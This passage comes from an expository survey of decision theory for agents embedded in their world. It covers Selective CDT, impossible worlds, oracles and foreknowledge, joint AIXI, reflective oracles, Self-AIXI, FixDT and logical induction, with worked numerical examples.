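If some hypotheses leave the choice open, the two theories can disagree. In a case adapted from one of theirs, P determines Bet 2, Q determines Bet 1, and R determines neither. The payoffs under P and Q are Ahmed's for P true and P false, and under R Bet 1 wins 10 and Bet 2 loses 10. Let the probabilities of P, Q and R be 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and suppose that under R the agent would take Bet 1 with probability 0.1. Then:

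| | Selective CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | (−0.01 + 0.1) / 0.02 = 4.5 | (−0.01 + 0.01) / 0.011 = 0 |
| Bet 2 | (0.98 − 0.1) / 0.99 ≈ 0.89 | (0.98 − 0.09) / 0.989 ≈ 0.90 |

Selective CDT differs from EDT in what the agent conditions on. Under EDT, the agent conditions on taking Bet 1, which is evidence for Q over R because Q guarantees that choice and R makes it unlikely. Under Selective CDT, the agent conditions only on the fact that the laws don't rule out Bet 1, so Q and R remain equally likely.

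Ahmed argues that views like this lead to taking one box in every Newcomb problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time can be redescribed as a 99% chance of a predictor who is certainly right and a 1% chance of one who is certainly wrong. Excluding the impossible outcomes then gives each option the same value as under evidential decision theory, so the agent takes one box. Sandgren and Williamson answer that "the predictor is right" is not a dependency hypothesis, so their formula cannot use it. Solomon still doubts, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, that their theory can recommend taking two boxes in every version of the problem.

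If the agent must be certain that an outcome would break the laws before she excludes it, a tiny doubt reverses the advice. For example, if P matches Suzie's choice only 99% of the time, all four outcomes are possible, so she takes Bet 1, although people who take it lose 89 cents on average. Sandgren and Williamson reply that even a small loss of certainty can turn an impossible outcome into a possible one. They also consider a lower threshold, which looks arbitrary wherever one puts it, and a rule that excludes an outcome when the agent *knows* that it would break the laws, but they leave the choice open.

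Elga describes a related proposal by Boris Kment. Roughly, the agent evaluates each option by assuming that it is compatible with every truth she cannot causally influence. For Suzie, this again gives −1 and 1. But if an agent is certain of determinism, an option is compatible with the whole past and all the laws only if she takes it. In this rough form, the rule would therefore give the same values as EDT even in an ordinary Newcomb problem, so it needs some restriction to remain causal.

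### Denying that there is a decision

Some causal decision theorists reply that Suzie has no decision to make, so CDT cannot give her bad advice. Howard Sobel argued that a consistent agent facing an infallible predictor cannot think that both actions are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson object that if Sobel's argument worked for Suzie, it would apply to every choice made by anyone who believes in determinism, because such a person thinks that the past and the laws allow only one action.

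James Joyce's version depends on how one describes the problem. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can consider "rain" and "no rain", which leave her choice open, without considering "rain, and the laws determine that I take the umbrella". Suzie's payoffs depend on what the laws determine, so she cannot avoid hypotheses that settle her choice. Joyce thinks that when she works through such hypotheses, she is finding out what she will do rather than choosing.

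Sandgren and Williamson find it strange that a choice should stop being a choice because the agent cares about what determined it. They also describe a case with three options in which each hypothesis rules out only one. Brackets mark the outcomes that the laws exclude:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | (100) | 0 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 10 | (0) | 10 |
| Option 3 | 10 | 10 | (0) |

Two options remain under every hypothesis, so the problem counts as a decision by Joyce's standard. If the three hypotheses are equally likely, CDT values option 1 at about 33 and the others at about 7, although option 1 can never pay anything. Selective CDT values the three options at 0, 10 and 10. So we cannot deal with excluded outcomes just by refusing to call the problem a decision.

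Schwarz now leans towards a different explanation of why CDT gives no advice in Ahmed's cases. In his preferred version of CDT, the agent evaluates an option by supposing that she takes it, and supposing this may be undefined for the propositions in these cases. There would then be no fact about what she should do. This avoids bad advice, but it leaves her options without values, and she still has to choose whether to raise or lower her hand.

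### Impossible worlds

Williamson and Sandgren treat the bet on the laws separately. They think the right hypotheses are "L is true" and "L is false". On these hypotheses, affirming L is worth C(L) and denying it is worth 1 − C(L), so Suzie should affirm L whenever she thinks it more likely true than false.

To justify this, they need the claim "if I had answered differently, L would still have been true" to be true, but no possible world with the same past makes it true. So, following Daniel Nolan, they also allow *impossible worlds*. In one such world, the past and the laws imply that Suzie affirms L, but she denies it anyway. This world is contradictory, but it provides an outcome for the option she does not take.

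Williamson and Sandgren address the usual worry that anything follows from a contradiction by ranking worlds by similarity. Nolan contrasts a world in which every sentence is true with one that is just like ours except that Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle, a geometrical construction mathematicians have proved impossible. The second is much more like the actual world. Likewise, the closest world in which Suzie denies L should contain one contradiction, at the moment of her choice, and otherwise be as ordinary as possible. Without some such limit, one could freely add any consequence to an impossible world, and every counterfactual with a false if-clause would be true.

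Elga's proof does not apply to impossible worlds because its first line assumes that if Suzie raises her hand and D is true, H must be true, and in an impossible world H may not be true. The drawback is that her probabilities on a supposition no longer follow the ordinary rules, and someone has to specify which contradictions are small. The approach is also not a return to EDT, because it holds the past fixed. On its own it therefore still recommends Bet 1 when Suzie bets on the past, so Williamson and Sandgren combine it with Selective CDT.

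For readers who dislike impossible worlds, they suggest reading the bet as a bet on whether the *actual* world obeys L. If it does, that would still be true whatever Suzie had answered. This reading gives the same recommendation using only possible worlds, but it fails for bets whose wording rules it out. For those bets, they need a further rule that the hypotheses in a decision must not depend on the agent's choice.

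Gallow takes a more direct approach and outlines a theory of counterfactuals on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise. The theory is meant to respect the idea that when we suppose a different choice, we should hold fixed whatever the choice does not cause.

### Knowing the future

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, applies the same idea to agents who have reliable information about the future. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin, and a bet on heads wins 100 dollars or loses 50. An oracle who sees the future tells the agent that the coin will land tails. She obviously should not bet. But if she uses the coin's 50% chance of heads to work out what would happen if she bet, the bet is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 dollars, and according to CDT she should take it.

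Gallow blames the account of supposition. He divides CDT into the agent's probabilities, her desires, and a function that specifies what each option would bring about in each possible world. This function should hold fixed everything causally independent of her choice, including how the coin lands. If it does, the bet is worth −50 and under CDT she should refuse it. This defence is convincing for the coin, because she can hold the toss fixed while supposing that she bets. But in Ahmed's cases, the past and the laws together imply her choice, so she cannot hold both fixed while supposing that she chooses otherwise.

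Not every difficulty with foreknowledge has this cause. Suppose that the agent must toss one of two coins. The black coin lands heads two times in three and wins her 90 dollars on heads, but loses her 90 on tails. The white coin usually lands tails and involves no bet. The oracle says that whichever coin she tosses will land tails. Let c be her probability of tossing the black coin. If she tosses it, she loses 90. If she tosses the white one, the oracle's report was about the white coin, and the black would still have been a good bet, worth 30 dollars on average. So the value of tossing the black coin is:

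30(1 − c) − 90c = 30 − 120c

This is positive if c is below 0.25 and negative if c is above 0.25, so CDT advises against whichever choice she expects to make. Gallow considers this a real fault in CDT, but an old one that does not depend on oracles. It arises whenever an agent tries to avoid someone who has predicted where she will go.

An oracle can also predict the choice itself. Suppose the agent can take $1 or $100, and the oracle says she will take the $1. Gallow thinks she should still take the $100. If the prophecy is right, she won't, but this only shows she will choose badly. As she forms the intention to take the $100, she gains evidence that the oracle was wrong or that she misheard, so she should not treat the prophecy as settled while she deliberates.

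Reuben Stern has proposed a decision theory in which she does hold such knowledge fixed. If the oracle says that she will take the 100, then to evaluate taking the 1 she has to suppose that she takes only the 1 and also takes only the 100. It is unclear what would happen then, so the worse option has no clear value, and the theory cannot rank it as worse. She might suppose first that she takes the 100 and then that she takes the 1, so that the later supposition cancels the earlier one. But Gallow points out that the oracle could say instead that she will be 100 dollars richer in ten minutes. Supposing that she takes the 1 does not cancel this, so both options appear to leave her 100 dollars richer, and the theory permits her to take the 1.

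## What if every hypothesis also predicts the agent's actions?

If an agent regards itself as part of the world, each of its hypotheses about the world also predicts what it will do, even without an outside predictor. Some of those predictions will be wrong. Most of the mathematical work on such agents starts from AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent that is separate from its environment, and changes its hypotheses to cover the agent's own actions.

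*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI's hypotheses as computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and return *percepts*, each an observation together with a reward. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its starting weight. When a percept arrives, AIXI multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that percept, then rescales the weights. The agent's actions alone never change the weights, because no program predicts them.

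### Actions as evidence

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an early account of AIXI, raised the possibility of treating the actions as random too, and conditioning on them. Wyeth and Hutter call an agent of this kind *joint AIXI*. Each of its hypotheses generates the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Before joint AIXI predicts what an action would lead to, it updates its weights as if it had seen itself take that action:

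w(H | h, a) = w(H) × P_H(h, a) / Σ w(G) × P_G(h, a), summed over all hypotheses G.

Here h is the history so far, a is the action, w(H) is the starting weight of hypothesis H, and P_H(h, a) is the probability H assigns to the history followed by the action. Supposing that the agent takes an action therefore shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it, which makes joint AIXI a sequential form of EDT.

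For example, suppose an agent choosing between the 5 and the 10 has two hypotheses. Under the first, the 10 is genuine and the agent takes it with probability 0.01. Under the second, the 10 is a worthless forgery and the agent takes it with probability 0.5. The 5 is genuine under both.

| | The 10 is genuine | The 10 is forged |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the agent takes the 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
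| Weight if it takes the 10 | 0.009 / 0.059 ≈ 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 0.85 |
| Weight if it takes the 5 | 0.891 / 0.941 ≈ 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.941 ≈ 0.05 |

EU(take 5) = 5  
EU(take 10) ≈ 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 0 = 1.5

So the agent takes the 5, although it began 90% sure that the 10 was genuine. AIXI would not change the weights and would value the 10 at 9. The mistake resembles Eve's in the cosmic ray case, because the agent treats an action it hardly ever expects to take as a sign that something is wrong.

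This agent can still recover. Each time it takes the 5, the first hypothesis gains weight because it predicted that choice better. If the same choice keeps coming up and the agent considers only its next payoff, it values the 10 at about 5.8 after three rounds and takes it in the fourth. Recovery is much slower if both hypotheses predict the agent's usual choice well. If they give probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.01 to the agent taking the 10, it takes the 5 about 240 times before switching. Joint AIXI plans further ahead, so it might take the 10 earlier just to find out whether it is forged.

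When joint AIXI supposes that it takes an action, every hypothesis that gives that action probability 0 loses all its weight, so joint AIXI never has to reason within a hypothesis that contradicts the action it is considering. But at least one hypothesis must give the action a positive probability, or the formula becomes 0/0. Meulemans and colleagues call a version of this requirement a *grain of uncertainty*, and note that a single hypothesis on which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy it. Such a hypothesis offers little protection, because if it is the only one on which the agent might take the 10, joint AIXI values the 10 at the average payoff in a world where everything happens at random.

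Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise between AIXI and joint AIXI. The agent uses each hypothesis to predict percepts given the actions, but not to predict the actions themselves, and updates its weights on percepts alone. For any actions, the resulting mixture gives each sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI or joint AIXI would give it. In the example, the weights would stay at 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent would take the 10.

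### What joint AIXI can learn

Before Wyeth and Hutter's paper, researchers usually assumed that joint AIXI would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter consider a very simple environment in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. By adapting a 2011 theorem about sequence prediction, they prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the next correct percept does not converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks towards 0. AIXI avoids this problem because one of its programs copies the action, so the probability AIXI gives to the whole run never falls below a fixed positive number.

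The failure is partly technical, because some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter also study a *normalized* version, which divides each probability by the total. If the two digits have probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, for example, these become 0.75 and 0.25. They prove that in every deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, the normalized version's probability for the next correct percept approaches 1, whatever the actions are. The copying environment is deterministic, so the original version must have assigned the missing probability to the sequence stopping, not to the wrong digit. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

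Both theorems are about the worst possible sequence of actions. Joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them matches its behaviour exactly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them. Joint AIXI may never choose a sequence that makes its learning fail, so nobody knows whether it would behave well when it chooses its own actions. The positive theorem also covers only the percepts that follow the actions taken, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will correctly predict the value of a bill it never takes.

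Wyeth and Hutter add that joint AIXI's decision rule is arguably "somewhat short-sighted". Joint AIXI plans ahead, but it predicts the next percept from only the history and the next action, without conditioning on the decisions it intends to make later. The action-evidential agent in the parasite example pays the doctor because it plans in the same way.

### Reflective oracles

Most guarantees about learning depend on *realizability*, the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. Joint AIXI violates this assumption because none of its hypotheses correctly describes its own behaviour. AIXI also violates it in any world that contains another AIXI.

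Adding the missing hypothesis may not help. Meulemans and colleagues explain why with an example of two players, each of whom has a list of policies the other might follow. Each player works out her best policy given her list, but that policy may not be on the other player's list. If the second player adds the first player's policy to her list, her own best policy may change to one that is missing from the first player's list.

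Some short lists avoid this problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Two players repeat a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy on the list cooperates until a particular round, or until either player defects if that happens first, and then defects forever. Whatever weights a player gives to these policies, her best reply is also on the list.

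Wyeth and colleagues use a *reflective oracle* to get a list that includes every computable policy. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions that may be impossible for any program to answer. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "does this program return 10 with probability above p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. It answers "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

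The contrary agent D, which no prediction routine could predict if D consulted it, can now ask the oracle about itself:

```
D():   ask the oracle: "does D return 10 with probability above 1/2?"
       if the answer is yes, return 5
       if the answer is no, return 10
```

Let r be the probability that the oracle answers "yes". D returns 10 only after a "no", so it returns 10 with probability 1 − r.

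1. If r is 1, D never returns 10, so the oracle should have answered "no".
2. If r is 0, D always returns 10, so the oracle should have answered "yes".
3. If r is between 0 and 1, the oracle is answering at random. It may do this only if D returns 10 with probability exactly 1/2. So 1 − r = 1/2, and r = 1/2.

The oracle therefore answers by tossing a fair coin, so D returns each bill half the time. D can still contradict any particular answer, but it can't falsify the claim that it returns 10 with probability 1/2.

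The oracle also has to handle programs that may never stop. Suppose a program returns 10 with probability 0.3, returns 5 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle divides the missing 0.5 between 10 and 5, so it treats the probability of a 10 as a number between 0.3 and 0.8. An agent can find this number to any precision by asking the oracle about different values of p.

According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), the oracle's randomness removes enough information that no one can use a reflective oracle to determine which programs stop. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate at least one. Its approximations get arbitrarily close to the oracle's answers, but the program cannot determine how close they are.

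If an agent like AIXI and its hypotheses can all consult the same reflective oracle, the hypotheses can include worlds that contain the agent. Wyeth and Hutter consider this version, *reflective AIXI*, an excellent way to model an agent inside its world. It faces a realizable problem, so there is no reason to treat its actions as an adversary's. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the policies computable with a reflective oracle include every computable policy, and also the best policies for agents who are uncertain which of these the others follow. When such agents play a known game repeatedly, they learn to predict each other and come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each policy is a best reply to the others. (Infra-Bayesianism, a different approach, gives up realizability instead of trying to restore it.)

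These agents still need unlimited computing power, and they must all consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify for separate players, but sensible for one agent modelling itself and its environment.

Consistency may also leave the agent's choice open. Suppose D follows the oracle's answer instead of doing the opposite, returning 10 after a "yes" and 5 after a "no". It then returns 10 with probability r, and r can be 0, 1/2 or 1. A reflective oracle may say "yes" with any of these probabilities, and nothing in its definition favours the one that earns the agent 10 dollars.

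### Uncertainty about one's own policy

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't know what policy it is following. It has one set of weights over environments and another over policies that it might be running. To evaluate an action, it predicts its later actions from the second set instead of searching for the best plan. If we leave out discounting of later rewards, the value of action a after history h is:

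V(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [u(e) + Σ ζ(b | h, a, e) × V(next, b)]

The first sum runs over the possible percepts e, and the second over the agent's possible next actions b. ξ is the average prediction of the environments, ζ is the average prediction of the policies, and u(e) is the reward in e. "Next" is the history extended by a and e. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value.

Professor Procrastinate can reason in the same way. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to have either of two policies. A diligent policy accepts the invitation with probability 0.9 and always writes the review after accepting. A lazy policy accepts with probability 0.5 and never writes. Since accepting is evidence of diligence, his probability of writing the review if he accepts is:

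(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

Accepting is therefore worth about 6.4 to him and declining is worth 6, so he accepts. If he ignored what accepting would reveal about him, he would put his probability of writing at 0.5, accepting would be worth only 5, and he would decline. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one formula in the original Self-AIXI paper leaves out this update, probably by mistake. They say that formula would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist instead of an evidential one.

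Self-AIXI's history fills with actions it chose because they looked best. If its weights over policies come to reflect this pattern, it begins to predict that it will keep choosing well. Catt and colleagues argued that its behaviour therefore approaches AIXI's. Their argument assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, but they did not construct a set of policies for which this is true.

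Wyeth and colleagues prove that the policies computable with a reflective oracle are such a set. They leave aside another assumption in the original argument, a technical one about how the agent behaves when it departs from its usual policy. Nobody has shown that this assumption holds for any set of policies and environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random, and offers a proof, without such assumptions, that this version eventually behaves close to optimally.

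Self-AIXI keeps its two sets of weights separate, so its actions are evidence about its policy but not about its environment. If the environment contains a copy of Self-AIXI, the agent can't use its own choice to predict what the copy will do.

### A single model of the agent and the world

Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their agents have one set of weights over universes, each of which includes the agent, and update those weights on both actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does.

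The convergence theorem for this approach requires the true universe, including the agent, to have positive starting weight. If it does, the agent's predictions of its own actions and percepts approach the true probabilities with probability 1. This condition is harder to satisfy than for an agent outside its environment, because the agent's policy depends on its starting weights, and changing those weights can change which universe is the true one.

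Meulemans and colleagues satisfy the condition with reflective oracles, and also with a new predictor, the *reflective universal inductor*, whose hypotheses can include programs that use the predictor itself. They prove that this predictor exists.

Such an agent behaves differently from an ordinary one only if it believes that its policy is connected with its environment. Meulemans and colleagues measure the strength of this connection in a universe by:

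log [ w(policy and environment) / (w(policy) × w(environment)) ]

This is 0 if the two are independent. They prove that if it is 0 for every universe, the agent behaves just like one that models its environment separately.

The connection matters most when the agent faces a copy of itself. They play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.5 to a universe in which it and its copy both cooperate, and 0.5 to one in which both defect. The ratio in the formula is then 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 2. The agent cooperates, because cooperating leaves only the first universe, where it expects 2, and defecting leaves only the second, where it expects 1.

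It may also cooperate with a player that is merely similar. Let c be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent does, and d the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent defects:

EU(cooperate) = 2c  
EU(defect) = 3d + (1 − d) = 1 + 2d

Cooperating is better if c − d is more than 1/2, that is, if the agent's cooperation raises the other's probability of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. This requires strong similarity. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should expect some similarity, because a universe whose inhabitants share code has a shorter description than one in which they are all different, so a rule that favours short programs gives the shared-code universe more weight.

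If every universe is deterministic, each one fixes all of the agent's actions and rewards. To evaluate an action, the agent discards the universes in which it acts differently and averages the rewards in the rest. It therefore never has to ask what would happen in a universe if it took an action that the universe rules out. Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents as acting as if their actions determined which universe they live in.

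But the convergence theorem covers only what actually happens. Suppose the agent always takes the 5. In the true universe it has no chance of taking the 10, so that universe contributes nothing to its estimate of the 10's value. The estimate comes entirely from false universes, and no observation corrects them because the agent never takes the 10. Realizability therefore does not ensure accurate estimates for actions the agent is certain not to take.

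Meulemans and colleagues discuss a similar weakness in ordinary Bayesian agents, which may follow a poor policy forever because they are convinced that deviating from it would be disastrous. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their own agents approach a *subjective* equilibrium in a repeated game, in which each agent's policy is best given its beliefs and its observations don't contradict those beliefs. An agent that wrongly thinks the 10 is forged can satisfy both conditions and take the 5 forever.

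### Beliefs that come true when held

When D did what the oracle told it, three answers were consistent, and D could not choose which one it received. In Demski's *FixDT*, the agent itself chooses among the consistent beliefs. Garrabrant came up with the name, which is short for "fixed-point decision theory".

The agent starts with a function f instead of a settled set of probabilities. The function takes probabilities the agent might adopt and returns the probabilities that would be accurate if it did. A *fixed point* is a set of probabilities that f leaves unchanged, so these probabilities are accurate if the agent adopts them. The agent must adopt a fixed point, and if there are several, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

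Suppose that a robot's arm responds to the robot's own probability p of taking the 10. Otherwise it takes the 5. Let the arm take the 10 with probability:

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

If the robot adopts a probability of 0.8, its arm takes the 10 with probability 0.896, so the belief is inaccurate as soon as the robot holds it. Only three values of p are accurate:

| Belief p | Probability of taking the 10 | Expected payoff |
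|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

The robot adopts the belief that it will certainly take the 10, and its arm takes the 10. It makes no separate decision about the arm, because choosing the belief determines the action. Eve's certainty that she would take 1 dollar instead of 100 was also self-fulfilling, but she had no rule that made her look for a better self-fulfilling belief.

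Some functions have no fixed point. One example comes from the statement "the agent gives this statement a probability below 1/2". If the agent's probability is below 1/2, the statement is true and the accurate probability is 1. If the agent's probability is 1/2 or above, the statement is false and the accurate probability is 0. The agent therefore can't give the statement an accurate probability, so Demski requires f to be continuous, meaning it has no jumps. A continuous function can drop very steeply from 1 to 0 near 1/2, but it must have a fixed point within that drop.

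FixDT avoids dividing by zero because the robot never has to condition on taking the 10 while certain it will take the 5. Instead, the robot compares whole beliefs, each of which would be true if the robot adopted it. But it adopts only one of them, so f also includes claims about what would happen if the robot believed something else. The robot has to learn whether these claims are true, and Demski doubts that it always can, because it sees which bill its arm takes but never sees f.

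For example, suppose the robot gives half its weight to the true function f and half to a rival, g(p) = p/2, which moves every probability halfway towards 0. The average of the two functions has only one fixed point, at 0, so the robot takes the 5. Both functions predicted this with certainty, so neither gains weight. The robot keeps taking the 5 and never discovers that it could have taken the 10.

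Demski suggests that an agent may be able to learn some fixed points but not others. If the robot adopts a probability of 0.9 for taking the 10, its arm takes it with probability 0.972. This experience pushes the robot's belief closer to 1, so 1 is an *attractive* fixed point. If it adopts 0.6, the arm takes the 10 with probability 0.648, which pushes the belief further from 1/2, so 1/2 is a *repulsive* fixed point. Evidence favours hypotheses that push the agent towards an attractive point and counts against those that push it towards a repulsive one.

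In this example the best fixed point is attractive only because of how the arm responds. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help cause them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network forecast, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and the number of runs keeps rising. The network could report figures 10% below its real estimates, but then the figures would no longer be accurate probabilities, and viewers could learn to adjust them back up.

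One could instead design the robot's arm to favour better outcomes, which would make good fixed points attractive. Demski objects that the arm would then have to judge which outcomes are better. If it can do that reliably, it might as well make the decision, and the robot is back to ordinary decision theory.

A reviewer of *FixDT* sees no harm in limiting the agent to attractive fixed points, and sketches how it could learn what it controls. The agent watches two devices, each with two positions. One responds to the agent's beliefs and the other behaves like a fair coin, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If the first device keeps matching the agent's predictions while the second looks random, the agent gives more weight to the hypothesis that it controls the first. It can then choose the fixed point that puts this device in the position it prefers. But if certainty about either position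 is repulsive, the only fixed point is to give each position a probability of one half, so the agent can't choose between them.

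## Can limited reasoning or trial and error supply an approximate utility?

Most agents modelled on AIXI have unlimited computing power, but a real agent's computing power is limited, and this can help it consider actions that it will not take. If it has not yet found the contradiction in "I take the 5", it can assign this hypothesis a probability and a utility, much as a mathematician can bet on an unproved conjecture. But the utility is useful only if something connects it to what would happen if the agent took the 5.

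### Impossible possible worlds

An agent is *logically omniscient* if it knows everything that follows from what it knows. In *Impossible states at work*, Cozic (2005) suspects that logical omniscience is the hardest idealization to remove from models of belief, and notes that models of decision-making inherit it.

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, describes a person who can have either 100 dollars or the contents of a box. She knows the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and holds 200 dollars otherwise. Suppose the digit is not 1. Her knowledge then implies that the box holds 200 dollars, so a logically omniscient person would take it. A real person has not worked out the digit and may prefer the 100 dollars.

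Standard decision theory describes uncertainty with a set of *states of the world*, each a complete and consistent description of how things might be. The digit is not a 1 in any consistent state, so the box pays 200 dollars in all of them, and the theory treats it as a gift of 200 dollars. To represent the person's doubt, one has to add a state in which the digit is a 1. Lipman credits the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, among others, with the point that either agents know all the consequences of their knowledge or some of the states are inconsistent. In 1975 Hintikka called the inconsistent states *impossible possible worlds*, because they are logically impossible but the agent considers them possible.

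Let w be the probability she assigns to the impossible world. If she cares only about the average amount, the box is worth 200 × (1 − w) dollars to her. If she thinks all ten digits are equally likely, w is 0.1, the box is worth 180 dollars, and she should take it. She can use this number here because the description of the box specifies what it would hold if the digit were a 1.

Other impossible worlds are harder to interpret. Lipman changes the example so the box now holds 200 × 1 dollars and the person doesn't realize that this is 200. Her doubt then requires a world in which multiplication works as usual but 200 × 1 is not 200. Or suppose someone learns that envelope a holds 10 dollars more than b, b holds 10 more than c, and c holds 10 more than a. Nobody could be expected to have sensible preferences among these envelopes. Leonard Savage, who developed the standard axioms for expected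 utility, suspected in 1967 that dropping logical omniscience would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

Lipman works backwards from a person's preferences, which lets him avoid asking about impossible information. He starts with what she would choose after learning each consistent set of facts. If two sets are logically equivalent but she reacts to them differently, he adds an impossible world in which one set is true and the other is not. His main theorem gives conditions under which her choices maximize expected utility over the enlarged set of worlds.

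One condition of Lipman's theory is that if an agent learns at least as much from A as from B, and at least as much from B as from C, then she learns at least as much from A as from C. An agent with time for only one deduction can violate this, because she may get from A to B, or from B to C, but not from A to C. Lipman acknowledges that his theory excludes such agents. This is a serious restriction, because lack of time is an obvious reason for missing a contradiction.

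The theorem also does little to limit the utilities. Each option must have its real payoff in the consistent worlds, and those worlds must have positive probability. But the payoffs in the impossible worlds can be whatever fits the person's choices. Under one version of the conditions, the theorem even covers an agent that takes the 5 instead of the 10. For example, give one consistent world and one impossible world a probability of 1/2 each:

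| | Consistent world | Impossible world | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Take the 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

These utilities describe the agent's choice, but they would not help it make a better one.

A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it stops early and uses a score for the position as an approximate utility. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) applies the same idea to any finite decision tree that is too large to examine in full. Where the agent stops, it substitutes its own evaluation for the unknown consequence, then calculates expected utilities as usual. In chess, the rules determine what follows every legal move, including moves the program will never make. An agent that is part of its environment has no such rules for its own actions, so its evaluations need some other basis.

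### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and to improve those probabilities over time. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner as a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price in dollars is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Every day a slow process of deduction proves more theorems, and the prices change. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if a program can compute it in polynomial time, which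 roughly means that the computing time does not grow explosively.

Suppose the market prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every large n. About one digit in ten seems to be a 7, and nobody knows a quick way to predict which ones. A trader could sell one share for each digit, collecting 30 cents per share and paying out 1 dollar about one time in ten. It would make about 20 cents a share for as long as the price stayed at 30 cents. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, long before anyone can calculate the digits.

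Some statements are never proved or refuted, so the market can never settle bets on them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction still gives them sensible prices. The method considers every way of labelling statements true or false that agrees with the theorems proved so far and obeys the basic rules for words such as "and" and "not". In each case, exactly one of P and not-P is true, so one share of each is worth 1 dollar in total. If the pair cost 90 cents, a trader could keep buying both at a profit, so the two prices must approach a total of 1 dollar.

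*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) includes a theorem that a computable logical inductor exists for any such process of deduction. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, because it uses resources inefficiently and most of its guarantees hold only after an unspecified and possibly very long time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory does not usefully estimate how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

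### Dividing by a small probability

What an agent's program returns is also a mathematical fact, so a logical inductor can give each action a probability before the program finishes. The agent can then estimate the value of an action by the same division as in EDT:

value of a ≈ E[U and A=a] / P(A=a)

A is the agent's action and U is its payoff. The numerator is the expected value of a quantity that equals U if the agent takes action a, and 0 otherwise.

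Suppose the agent thinks that it will take the 5 with probability 0.1. Taking the 5 pays 5, so the correct numerator is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the estimate is 0.5/0.1 = 5. A small error in the numerator makes little difference. But suppose the agent is nearly certain that it will not take the 5, and gives it a probability of 0.0001. The correct numerator is now 0.0005, and the same error makes the estimate meaningless:

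| P(A=5) | Correct numerator | Numerator if wrong by 0.002 | Estimated value of the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.498 to 0.502 | 4.98 to 5.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | −0.0015 to 0.0025 | −15 to 25 |

Adding that the payoff must be between 0 and 10 would not help, because every number in that range is still possible. The error in the estimate is the error in the numerator divided by P(A=a), so the estimate is worst for the actions the agent is least likely to take.

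More time to reason may not solve this. The error in the numerator should shrink as the prices improve, but the probability of an action the agent never takes also shrinks, possibly faster. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) credit Garrabrant with pointing out that maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities fails for this kind of reason.

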